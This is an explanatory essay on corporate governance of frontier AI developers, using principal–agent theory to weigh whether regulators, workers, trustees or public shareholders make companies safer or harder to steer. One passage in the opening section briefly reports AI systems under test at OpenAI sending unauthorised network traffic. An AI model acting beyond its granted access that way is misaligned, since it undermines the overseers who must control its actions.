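# Do more principals make AI developers safer or harder to steer?

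## What a principal is and how an AI developer comes to have several

Principal–agent theory is the branch of economics about people who act on behalf of others. A *principal* wants something from an agent and has some means of rewarding, punishing or overruling it. The *agent* does the work and knows more about it than the principal does. Examples of principal and agent are a patient and a doctor, a landlord and a tenant farmer, and a company's owners and its managers. At a frontier AI developer (one of the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable AI models), the agent is the management, meaning the chief executive and the senior staff who decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. The principals are whoever can punish management for a decision or stop it.

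Who an AI developer's principals should be is now a practical question. Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, and in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who can say no to such a company. Most proposed answers add a principal, such as a regulator, a body of trustees, the workforce, or the state as a shareholder. People who want safer AI disagree about whether adding principals helps.

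### Two ways for an agent to drift

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes the relation between a principal and an agent. The agent chooses among several actions, and the choice affects both of them. Beforehand, the principal sets a rule for what the agent will receive, depending on what the principal later observes. If the principal could observe everything, there would be little difficulty, because it could pay for the right action. The difficulty comes from uncertainty combined with unequal information, and Arrow divides it into two types, hidden action and hidden information.

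Suppose an AI developer's managers have just finished training a model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for another month. Their principals would all prefer more testing, but the managers would rather release it now because a rival is close behind and bonuses depend on revenue.

*Hidden action* is conduct that the principal cannot see, typically effort. Suppose management announces that it will take the month, and does delay the release. Nobody outside can tell whether the testers spent those weeks hunting for dangerous behaviour or rerunning checks that the model already passes. Arrow adds that the outcome must depend only partly on the action, because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome. When accidents are rare, that inference is almost impossible. Suppose a real month of testing cuts the chance of a serious incident over the next year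 from 4 per cent to 2 per cent (the figures are invented), and a regulator starts out thinking real and sham testing equally likely. After a year without an incident, the regulator should put the chance that the testing was real at only 50.5 per cent. Even an incident would only lower it to one in three.

With *hidden information*, by contrast, the principal may see the action and still be unable to judge it. Suppose management releases a model today. Everybody knows about the release, but only management knows whether last week's internal tests turned up something odd, so only management can judge whether the release was reasonable.

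A developer can know more than its principals and still know too little. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that in May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI systems under test, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. If a principal had demanded in June everything the company knew, it would have learned about the traffic but not its wider significance.

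Arrow acknowledged a weakness in the models of the time: they reward and punish the agent only in money, while real agents also respond to the threat of dismissal, to reputation and to professional ethics. The same caution applies to AI developers, where several of the most important powers over management are not financial.

### Voting together and acting alone

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) extended the theory from one principal to several. It treats a company's shareholders as one principal, even though they often disagree, because company procedures force them to reach a single decision about how to pay management. By contrast, a firm may answer to several levels of government, or to several agencies at the same level, each of which taxes or regulates it in pursuit of its own objectives without consulting the others. This is *common agency*, in which several principals,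 each with its own means of influence, act separately on one agent. Parties who must first agree or vote, and who then act on the agent as one, form a *collective principal*. A board of directors is an example.

The difference shows in what management hears. Under common agency it responds to the sum of what everybody offers and threatens. If principal 1 sets a reward schedule *y*₁, principal 2 sets *y*₂ and so on up to *J* principals, then the agent cares about

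*y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ⱼ (with *j* running up to *J*)

and about nothing else in the arrangement. Suppose a regulator will fine the company $50 million if it skips the month of testing, while investors have promised $80 million for a release on schedule. Releasing now is worth a net $30 million, a figure that neither party chose. Had the same two parties sat on one board, they would have had to fight it out first and then send management one instruction. (Separate action need not be wasteful: Bernheim and Whinston proved that under certain conditions it leads to the same result as full cooperation.)

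For telling the two arrangements apart in practice, the political scientist Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, offers a usable test: can this party reward, punish or redirect the agent without anyone else's consent? The US Congress can do it to a federal agency, and so can the president, so the agency has two principals. A single member of the UN Security Council cannot do it to the weapons inspectors whom the Council sent to Iraq after the war of 1991. In 1995 the inspectors set up a unit to uncover concealed weapons work, against Russian opposition. Later Russia and France complained that the inspections were too aggressive. The inspectors carried on under their original mandate, because new orders needed the assent of all five permanent members and the five did not agree. Deadlock inside a collective principal had left the agent with a good deal of freedom. (Tierney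 applies the phrase "common agency" to both arrangements. Bernheim and Whinston's narrower use is the handier one for companies.)

Adding a worker to a developer's board makes the board a larger collective principal. The new director can argue, persuade and vote, but has no separate power over management after losing a vote. Giving a regulator the power to fine the company creates an additional principal, which management must take into account whatever the board thinks. These reforms change different things, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, even though people describe both as giving more parties a say.

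Developers acquire principals in two ways, which match Bernheim and Whinston's distinction between delegated and intrinsic agency. Agency is *delegated* when several parties choose to entrust decisions to the same agent, as investors do when they put money into a company whose managers will spend it. It is *intrinsic* when the agent already has the right to make a decision that affects other people, and those people or their governments step in to influence that decision. A company can turn down an investor, but it can't turn down a tax authority unless it closes or moves away. Founders may also create a principal on purpose, for instance by giving trustees the right to appoint directors, and a public authority can extract new powers when the company needs its consent, as California's attorney general did when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

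### Who might be added, and with what levers

A *lever* is a power that one principal can use without the others' consent. Four groups are often suggested as candidates for more levers. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make the important choices without political accountability, and wants governance that represents the public. Ferreras (2025), in *Corporate Governance for Ethical AI Development*, argues that safe development requires giving AI workers a real say in company decisions, beyond whistleblower protection. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* combines both ideas, proposing employee empowerment, public input and co-ownership of models. Investors are already principals, so no one needs to argue for including them.

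| Group | Influence through a shared decision | Levers it can use alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies (regulators, legislatures, attorneys general) | Votes, if the state owns shares | Licences, fines, lawsuits, public contracts |
| Investors | Votes at shareholder meetings, board seats | Refusing further funding; vetoes that a contract grants them |
| Workers | Board seats | Resignation, strikes |
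| Trustees for the public | Votes among the trustees | For the trust as a body: appointing and removing directors, or a veto over releases |

Most of these groups appear in both columns because their members vote together but can leave on their own. Workers without a majority on any board can still walk out. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, Stokel-Walker recounts, an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors preceded his return four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their own seats. One researcher who resigns has much less influence than several hundred who threaten to, but each of them can resign without permission.

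A developer's need for money can also add principals. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that AI development needs so much capital that the leading companies end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. According to the filing that Lévesque cites, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company in that position has reason to listen to whoever may fund it next, including people who do not yet own shares.

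Public bodies have the longest list of possible levers, but they do not necessarily hold them. A bank supervisor can, in extreme cases, withdraw a bank's licence. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies no comparable power over AI. It told them to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can choose to give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order's text, quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, disclaims any new mandatory licence or preclearance. Agencies given access can examine a model, but the order does not let them hold back its release.

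A state can also become a principal by owning part of a developer. Altman floated the idea of giving US sovereign funds 5 per cent of the leading AI companies, according to a Financial Times story cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). On its own, a stake of that size would make the government a small part of a collective principal, with much less influence than a power to fine would give it.

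This definition excludes some parties that look like overseers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe independent evaluators as able to inspect and warn but not to stop anything. Members of the public who tell pollsters they want a pause can't impose one either, except through the governments they elect. The line is not perfectly sharp, because a damning report can drive away a company's customers. An evaluator with the right to publish can punish a company in that sense, though this power is much weaker than a veto.

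Principals are usually agents too. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a nested chain in which society relies on governments, governments on AI laboratories, and boards on executives. Trustees who appoint directors are principals of the board and agents of the public they are supposed to protect. Hidden action and hidden information can therefore arise at every link, and any new overseer also has to be overseen.

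### Safer, and harder to steer

Arguments about adding principals tend to confuse two outcomes. A developer becomes *safer* when its models become less likely to cause serious harm, regardless of who suffers the harm or whether any principal cares about it. It becomes *harder to steer* when its principals get less of what they jointly want.

The second definition needs a benchmark, because principals who disagree do not obviously want anything jointly. Bernheim and Whinston compare what happens when the principals act separately with what would happen if they cooperated fully to maximise their combined gains, net of what they pay the agent. The shortfall is the loss from acting separately. It excludes some drift that would remain even if the principals were perfectly united, because they still could not see everything that management does.

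How safe a developer is and how hard it is to steer can vary independently. Suppose four public bodies can each veto releases, and each has its own list of required tests. A useful model goes unreleased for a year, although all four would have settled for two months of testing if they had talked. The model harms nobody, but the principals get less than they jointly wanted, so the developer is both safer and harder to steer. Now suppose a single owner wants speed above everything and management delivers it. That developer is very easy to steer, but the people affected by its work may be in considerable danger.

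Having several principals can weaken an agent's incentives even when the principals want the same thing. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) studies interest groups that share a goal and try to motivate a politician whose effort they cannot observe. They can offer rewards but cannot collect payments back. Because each group enjoys only a fraction of the benefit, each *free-rides* by leaving part of the cost of motivating the politician to the others, and the politician makes too little effort. For an AI developer, the effect on safety depends on which effort is reduced. If it is safety testing, the principals get less than they want and the models are more dangerous, but if it is the effort to beat a rival to market, the world might be a little safer.

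There are three positions in the field. The first, which Austin and Ferreras support from different sides, is that more principals make a developer safer because they bring in people whose interests executives and investors now leave out. The second is that more principals make a developer harder to steer, because the principals free-ride or pull in different directions while management gains room to choose among them. *Multiple principals, multiple problems* (Voorn, Genugten and Thiel, 2019) calls a version of this the multiple principal problem. The third, which is closest to the view of Rosenbacke and colleagues, is that the number of principals matters less than how the powers to build, check and stop are divided and connected.

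## The case that more principals make developers safer

People who want AI developers to answer to more principals talk about democracy, jobs and who will get hurt, and rarely use the language of agency theory. There are four fairly distinct arguments for their position. Economists and political scientists worked out the less obvious ones before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### The people who bear the harm have no vote

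The leading developers all say they have a duty to the public. In the mission statements that Lévesque collects, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise to benefit humanity, and OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must act in another party's interests, and that party can normally sue if it doesn't. Humanity can't sue OpenAI, and it has no votes at shareholder meetings. Shareholders have the votes, and some shares carry more votes than others. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic went public, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general matters.

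Shareholders bear only part of the damage that a company does. Suppose a release would earn them $2 billion and carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people (the figures are invented). The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can lose at most that much on their shares, and their expected loss is only $1 billion. They still come out $1 billion ahead on average, so managers who serve them faithfully will go ahead with the release.

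A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, applies the same reasoning to lost jobs, which it calls "costs imposed on workers and the public while benefits accrue primarily to AI developers". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) identifies a similar gap in the company's original plan of December 2024: if the new for-profit company had grossly disregarded its charitable mission, "only shareholders would have recourse".

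Economists would usually try to make the company pay for the damage through a tax, a fine or a lawsuit. Somebody needs the power to collect, so this remedy also requires a principal who isn't a shareholder, though it may require only one. The case for several public overseers rests on the worry that a single one won't keep acting in the public's interest.

### A divided regulator is harder to buy

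An overseer is *captured* when it comes to serve the company it oversees. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting oversight among several regulators can protect against capture even when none of them is public-spirited.

In a simplified example with invented figures, a developer wants to hide two facts about a new model, that it helps people make biological weapons and that it is very good at hacking. If neither fact comes out, the developer gains $80 million from an unrestricted release. If one comes out, the government restricts the release and the developer gains $20 million. If both come out, the developer gains nothing. An overseer who discovers a fact can report it or keep quiet in return for a favour, such as a well-paid job later.

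A single agency that investigates both matters knows what it has found, so it knows that its silence is worth $80 million if it has both facts and $60 million if it has only one. To keep the agency honest, the public must make reporting at least as attractive as the company's best offer, whether through money, budgets or promotions. This requirement, which economists call a collusion-proofness constraint, is expensive in this case.

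Now suppose one agency covers biology and another covers hacking, and neither knows what the other has found. The biology agency has evidence and must decide how much to ask the company for in return for silence. If the hacking agency has found nothing, the company would pay $60 million. If the hacking agency is about to report, the government will restrict the release anyway, so silence about biology is worth only $20 million to the company. A biology agency that wants to be certain of a deal therefore can't ask for more than $20 million, and a reward of that size is enough to make it report.

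The result depends on that wish for certainty. Laffont and Martimort found that it holds when the company's preferences or the order of moves change, as long as regulators make only "safe" offers, which the company will accept whatever its private circumstances. In the example, a biology agency willing to risk refusal would ask for $60 million. If there is an even chance that the hacking agency has found nothing, the company pays half the time. Otherwise it refuses, and the biology agency reports and collects its $20 million. The biology agency would average $40 million this way, so the $20 million reward no longer keeps it honest. The reward would also fail if the two agencies shared their findings before talking to the company.

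Overseers can also become lenient without any bargain, because they have come to share the company's views. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, allow for a regulator who identifies with the industry, and they treat public hearings as a chance for advocacy groups to act as watchdogs and change the proposed rule. Separating approval from investigation may help here, because an agency that approved a model would embarrass itself by later discovering that the model was dangerous, while a separate investigator would not. In US aviation, for example, one agency certifies aircraft and another investigates crashes.

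### Paying people to disagree

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two biased experts can be better than one neutral expert at investigating a question, such as whether a model is safe.

Suppose a board must decide what to do with a new model. There may be evidence that the model is more dangerous than it looks, and there may also be evidence that it is more useful. Searching for either kind costs an investigator *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If only evidence of danger turns up, the board delays the release. If only evidence of usefulness turns up, it releases the model at once. If both turn up, or neither, it runs a limited trial. The board can't see how hard anyone searched (this is hidden action again), so it can base an investigator's pay only on the decision.

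With one investigator, the board has a problem. A limited trial follows from finding everything and also from doing nothing, so paying for that outcome would reward idleness. The board must instead pay a reward *w* only when it delays or releases. An investigator who makes both searches earns *w* if exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). One who makes a single search earns it with probability *x*. Making both is worthwhile only if

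2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* ≥ *xw* − *K*, which means *w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

As *x* approaches one half the required reward grows without limit, and from there on no reward works. The trouble is that the second search may cancel out the first. (This assumes the investigator plans both searches in advance. Somebody who has already found one piece of evidence has even less reason to look for the other.)

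Now hire two advocates and pay one only if the board delays and the other only if it releases at once. When both search, each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and an advocate who does nothing never wins. The required reward is

*w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

With *x* = 0.4 and *K* = $1 million, the lone investigator needs a reward of $12.5 million and earns it 48 per cent of the time, so the board pays $6 million on average for searching that costs $2 million. Each advocate needs about $4.2 million and earns it 24 per cent of the time, so the board pays the pair $2 million on average. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in which pay can also depend on the evidence agents hand over, likewise finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

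AI developers already have well-paid advocates for release in the executives whose bonuses rise with revenue. Far fewer people gain when the company delays a release for a good reason. A director elected by workers or appointed by the public might advocate for such delays. But advocates don't need power over the decision, just as a barrister has no power over the verdict. The argument therefore supports having decision-makers hear from more people, and it supports adding a director who can be outvoted about as well as it supports giving a regulator a veto.

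### Spare overseers

Aircraft have duplicate instruments because instruments fail. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied the same reasoning to government, where reformers tended to see duplication and overlap as waste. Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985) and applied it to public transport agencies in American cities.

If one overseer misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, three who fail independently will all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. That low figure depends on their independence. If they all rely on tests that the company supplies, and one dangerous model in ten passes those tests, at least 10 per cent of dangerous models will get through, however many overseers there are.

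Unlike advocates, redundant overseers need the power to act. They protect the public only if any one of them can stop a release alone, which also means more false alarms, and only if none becomes less careful because the others are watching.

### Which levers the current proposals would create

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) was an early survey of how managers, workers and investors could steer an AI company towards the public interest, and how outsiders such as competitors, industry consortia and nonprofits could do the same. Several proposals since 2025 would go further and create new powers by law.

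Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI-related receipts to give half their equity to a public fund run by a seven-member commission. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on everybody's accumulated knowledge and that the public should be able to "block decisions that hurt our citizens". The same month, Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed published *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a plan that would give publicly chosen directors a majority of board seats.

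Other proposals call for worker-elected directors. *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which Sanders commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, recommends them at all large corporations. So does *Towards a Right to Shape AI* (2026), by the International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, drawing on a report that Ferreras and colleagues wrote for the Spanish government. Neither proposal is specific to AI developers.

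OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for the federal government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 with the framework Anthropic published eight days later.

| Proposal | New party | What it could do without anyone else's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Public fund with half the shares and half the board | Defeat any motion that needs a majority |
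| Abdul for Senate | Public directors with half the seats plus one | Voting together, order a halt or dismiss the chief executive |
| International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work | Worker directors with half the seats at firms of more than 1,000 people, a third at smaller ones | With half the seats and voting together, defeat motions; through a works council, refuse AI systems in the workplace |
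| Senate HELP Committee minority staff | Worker directors with at least 45 per cent of seats | Nothing, if they hold only the minimum and the other directors unite |
| Anthropic's framework | Federal government | Block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Federal evaluator | Evaluate, but not block |

Sanders's bill would give public directors half the votes on the board, enough to defeat a motion, unless the chair has a casting vote, but not to pass one. If management can release a model without asking the board, the public directors could not stop the release unless another director joined them. The bill tries to make joining them easy. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis, the fund's directors must pursue public goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them, or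 other directors who agreed with them, for doing so.

The works council's veto covers AI that a company uses on or alongside its own staff, so it would not cover selling a model to the public. But it might well cover an AI developer's use of its own models to write code and do research.

Some of these proposals fit the theory poorly. The same seven commissioners would hold half the votes at every large AI company, which is close to the opposite of separating regulators. American Action Forum predicts that companies would capture the public directors and use them to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. (Sanders could reply that the fund would work alongside other regulators rather than replace them.) Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further towards a single public owner. OpenAI's blueprint would add a federal evaluator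 but override state law, which on balance could leave the company with fewer principals than before. The Institute for Security and Technology found the override far more fully specified than the methods for measuring risk.

### What the newcomers must be like

All of this assumes that the new principals care about safety. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay, gives reasons to expect that staff at AI companies will: they hear more criticism than executives do, and have less ego at stake and less incentive to maximise the share price. The essay concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred at these companies, where staff may hold shares too.

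The effect of adding a government as a principal depends a lot on how it gets involved. The 5 per cent stake that Altman floated would be worth about $42.6 billion in OpenAI's case, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that Washington would then have a financial interest in whether to limit a release. Sanders's commissioners would have to promote public safety, but also worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill's summary reserves one seat for AI safety expertise and another for public safety. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone 1000 a Month* (2026) describes seats for the AI industry and national security instead.

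The added principals must also be able to see what the developer is doing. Staff see the most because they run the tests. A public director who attends a few meetings a year sees mostly what management chooses to present, and a government agency sees what the law or the company allows.

Finally, overseers must act, since "power does not deploy itself," as Brookings puts it. Delaying a release for a month costs the company a sum that its accountants can calculate, but if the delay prevents an accident, nobody will ever know it did. This makes it tempting for each overseer to leave the unpopular decision to another.

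## The case that more principals make developers harder to steer

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, and on Monday its testers find signs that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company has four days to decide whether to hold it back. Critics of adding principals would expect a company with many of them to handle that week badly. Most of their arguments come from an older dispute about whether managers should serve shareholders alone or all of a company's *stakeholders*, meaning employees, customers, suppliers, neighbours and anyone else its decisions affect.

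### Two aims and no exchange rate

The best-known argument comes from the economist Michael Jensen, who wrote in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that nobody can maximise two things at once unless they always rise and fall together. For example, the first three weeks of testing might make a model both safer and more profitable, because they catch faults that would embarrass the company. After that, each extra week makes the model a bit safer but costs some revenue. A manager told to maximise both safety and profit would have to test for at least three weeks, but could stop after four weeks, ten weeks or a year and still be following orders.

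Jensen wanted managers to be judged by a single score, the company's long-run market value. He thought they should still look after workers and customers, but only as far as this raises the score. Without a single score, Jensen argued, directors can't tell a good manager from a bad one, and self-interested managers benefit most.

Tirole (2001), in *Corporate Governance*, is more sympathetic to the stakeholder ideal but doubts that anyone can implement it. A share price gives a running estimate of how today's decisions will affect future profits, but no market price measures how they affect staff or neighbours, so there is no such measure on which to base a bonus for treating those groups well. Letting stakeholders sue would not help much, because management can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gains from it. In one of Tirole's examples, a manager chooses a brother-in-law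 as supplier and justifies the choice by saying that the brother-in-law's factory is kind to the environment.

Tirole infers that a stakeholder company would have to pay its managers a flat salary, because paying them for profit alone would make them neglect everything else. The managers would then work mainly for their reputations. But reputation is also a weak incentive when the people judging a manager don't know which of several goals the manager was pursuing.

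Anthropic describes itself as a company created to "balance commercial success with generating social and public good". That aim is consistent with either releasing a model or delaying it. In the week of the biological weapons finding, an executive who wants to release can talk about the patients the model will help, and one who wants to delay can talk about pandemics.

This is a good argument for fixing an exchange rate between aims, but it doesn't follow that the stock market should set the rate. A board could tell management to count each expected death as a loss of $10 million. Or it could forbid the release of any model that fails a certain test, whatever the revenue. That rule limits what management may do in pursuit of profit, so management wouldn't have to balance one aim against another.

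Share value is also a poor measure of success for a company that could do enormous damage. Jensen accepted that maximising it serves society only if companies pay for the harm they do to others, and he left it to governments to make them pay. Tirole argues that if anyone could measure the harm to stakeholders, the company could compensate them, and the objection to share value would disappear. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so a manager who maximises share value will ignore any damage beyond that amount.

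Jensen's complaint applies mainly to collective principals, such as a board that can't settle its disagreements and so gives management a vague mandate. Separate principals avoid this problem if each puts a price on what they care about, since management can add up the prices and maximise the total. But if they issue incompatible orders, management can choose which one to disobey.

### Owners who want different things

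The legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) why so few companies have owners of different kinds. His answer, restated in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), is that voting works poorly when the voters want different things. Owners spend time informing each other, arguing, and making and breaking coalitions, and the votes can produce bad decisions. For example, nine directors might vote on a month's delay, with five representing groups that would each lose $10 million from it and four representing groups that would each gain $50 million. The delay would be worth $150 million overall, but it would be rejected by five votes to four.

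Hansmann points to how far owners go to avoid such conflicts. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risks. Leading law firms once commonly divided their profits strictly by age, which removed any financial reason to work hard but gave the partners less to fight about. Local operators often jointly own the central organisation of a hardware chain, but rarely that of a fast-food chain. Hansmann suggests this is probably because a fast-food chain must be ready to expel members who let standards slip, and co-owners find it hard to expel each other. Employees should be good at monitoring managers, yet they seldom own large companies, so Hansmann concludes that the ability to monitor does not determine ownership.

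Hansmann admits that this is an inference from casual observation, and it doesn't show whether the arguing or the bad decisions do more harm. Two or three owners with different interests often manage to negotiate. *When Should Control Be Shared?* accepts that diverse interests promote deadlock but disputes that this is why a single group usually owns a company.

The argument has a bigger problem when applied to AI. Hansmann reasons that competition weeds out inefficient forms of ownership, and by efficient he means keeping costs low for the people who deal with the company, such as its investors, workers, suppliers and customers. Most victims of a pandemic would have had no dealings with the developer, so their losses aren't counted. Competition could therefore eliminate every developer with a mixed board even if those boards were preventing disasters.

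### Reaching a decision by Friday

A model by Tirole and Patrick Rey shows how a mixed board can fail even when its members would agree if they all knew the facts. In it, one party has studied a proposal, the other hasn't, and each needs the other's consent.

In the Friday case, say a director elected by workers has read the test report and asks the board to hold the model back. The deciding vote belongs to an investors' director who hasn't read it. Suppose that out of a hundred releases, ten are so dangerous that holding them back would save investors $500 million each in lawsuits, while holding back any of the other ninety would cost investors $100 million. If the workers' director objects only to the ten dangerous releases, the investors' director should agree every time without reading the report.

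Suppose the workers' director also objects to sixty of the harmless releases, perhaps because staff are tired of rushed launches. Agreeing to all seventy requests would save investors $5 billion and cost them $6 billion. An investors' director who can't tell the requests apart does better to refuse them all, including the ten that matter. The workers' director then has little reason to read the next report carefully. Rey and Tirole found that shared control weakens the incentive to become informed when conflicts are likely, which is also when the parties most need protection from each other.

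The investors' director could fix this by reading the report too. Four days may be enough time to read it, but perhaps not to argue about what ambiguous results mean.

Tirole doesn't conclude that one group should always have control. Undivided control is quick but biased, and the bias does the most damage when interests differ sharply. A board of investors, for example, might decide quickly but be biased toward releasing a model. Even if workers and shareholders have trouble agreeing, shared control could do less harm than leaving the decision to shareholders alone.

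When the board can't agree, the outcome also depends on the default. The model goes out if the board has to act to stop it, but is held back if release needs the board's approval. So critics are right to worry about a slow board mainly where release is the default. Requiring approval for release doesn't help once the model is in use, though. If the testers' finding came a week after release, the board would have to agree to withdraw the model, which would stay available while they argued.

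This kind of deadlock affects collective principals. A regulator that can halt a release on its own doesn't need to persuade the investors' director. Critics of separate principals usually complain that they free-ride, which weakens management's incentives. Managers may also play their overseers against each other under either arrangement, as critics have accused Volkswagen and the American mortgage company Fannie Mae of doing.

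### What directors did when the law let them protect others

Perhaps directors would protect outsiders without workers or public representatives beside them, if the law allowed it. More than thirty US states have passed *constituency statutes*, mostly since the 1980s, that let directors consider employees, suppliers, local communities and others when deciding whether to sell the company. Labour unions supported these laws because they feared that takeovers would bring layoffs.

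*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined how directors used this freedom when selling listed companies to private equity firms. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong reasons to cut costs. By one estimate cited in the paper, their purchases of listed companies reduce employment by 13 per cent over two years, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to ask for protection for them. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita looked for every such sale between 2000 and 2019 that was worth at least $50 million and governed by such a statute, leaving out states where companies could opt in or out. They found 110 sales in 17 states and read the merger agreements and the documents sent to shareholders.

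| Group | What the sellers obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A price 30 per cent above the market price, on average |
| Top executives | An average of $24.5 million per team, on top of gains on their own shares; in a third of deals, a commitment to keep the chief executive or other executives |
| Employees | Limits on firing in 3 per cent of deals; in 68 per cent, temporary protection of pay and benefits for those whom the buyer kept, typically for a year |
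| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters where it was in 8 per cent of deals; a pledge to continue local investment or charity in 4 per cent |
| Customers | A promise about privacy in one deal |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

Even these figures overstate the protection the directors obtained, because in 94 per cent of the deals the agreement expressly denied employees and other outsiders any right to enforce the promises made to them. The sellers of Heinz, the food company, obtained pledges about its headquarters and its local investment or charity. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh, which the sale documents had named as the brand's global home.

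Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that incentives explained the directors' behavior. Directors and executives own shares, so they gain from a higher price, and protecting employees costs the buyer money and may lower that price. Bebchuk and colleagues also considered whether directors had misunderstood the law, worried about the courts or the shareholders' vote, or followed professional habit, but found none of these explanations convincing. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) had already argued from the same incentives that stakeholders would not benefit from this kind of discretion.

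The study has no comparison group of sales in states without such laws. The authors reply that they don't need one, because there was almost no protection even with the laws in place, so the laws can't have produced much. That seems right. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. A sale is often the last important decision that directors make, while a board that approves a dangerous model will probably still be there when the model causes harm. Directors may care more about outsiders when they expect to answer for the consequences.

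More importantly, the constituency statutes didn't add a principal, since they gave workers no vote and towns no right to sue. The findings therefore count against relying on directors' goodwill, and they give some reason to worry about public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, for-profit companies whose directors must balance a public purpose with shareholders' interests. That duty is stronger than most constituency statutes, which only permit directors to consider other interests, but somebody still has to enforce it. Supporters of more principals can fairly cite the study as evidence that workers and the public need powers of their own. Bebchuk and Tallarita favour protection by law, and fear that faith in stakeholder-minded directors will reduce the pressure for it.

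### A few people who believe in the mission

If broad boards argue and ordinary directors follow the share price, a company might do better to entrust its mission to a few people who believe in it. Charities work roughly like this. Tirole attributes their success to idealistic employees who get satisfaction from doing good, and Hansmann thinks that pride, professionalism and identification with the organisation's goals motivate nonprofit managers in place of profit. People who share a purpose also have less to negotiate, so a small group could agree within days to stop a release, provided they had the power.

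Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust partly follows this idea. Frazier's *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. A large enough majority of stockholders can override them, but the required majority grows over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust, attributes this increase partly to the greater need for commitment as the technology becomes more powerful. It reports that the company regards the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

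Having no financial interest removes a trustee's reason to favour shareholders, but it doesn't supply a reason to do the work of reading test reports. Tirole warns that it would be naive to expect the charity model to work in general, because most people put their own welfare above society's. A small group may also lose its commitment, or turn out to have been committed to the wrong thing, and then somebody needs the power to replace it. Hansmann points out that a nonprofit can survive indefinitely while earning no return on its capital, because it has no owners who could demand one.

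A small group also needs the cooperation of the people it leaves out, which OpenAI's board lacked when it dismissed Altman.

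## The case that the division of powers matters more than the number

People who hold the third position care less about how many principals a developer has than about who may do what, alone, and when, because one person with the authority to halt a release can do more to stop it than twelve who can only give advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask every developer three questions. Who inside the company can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when the company builds models faster than anyone can check them?

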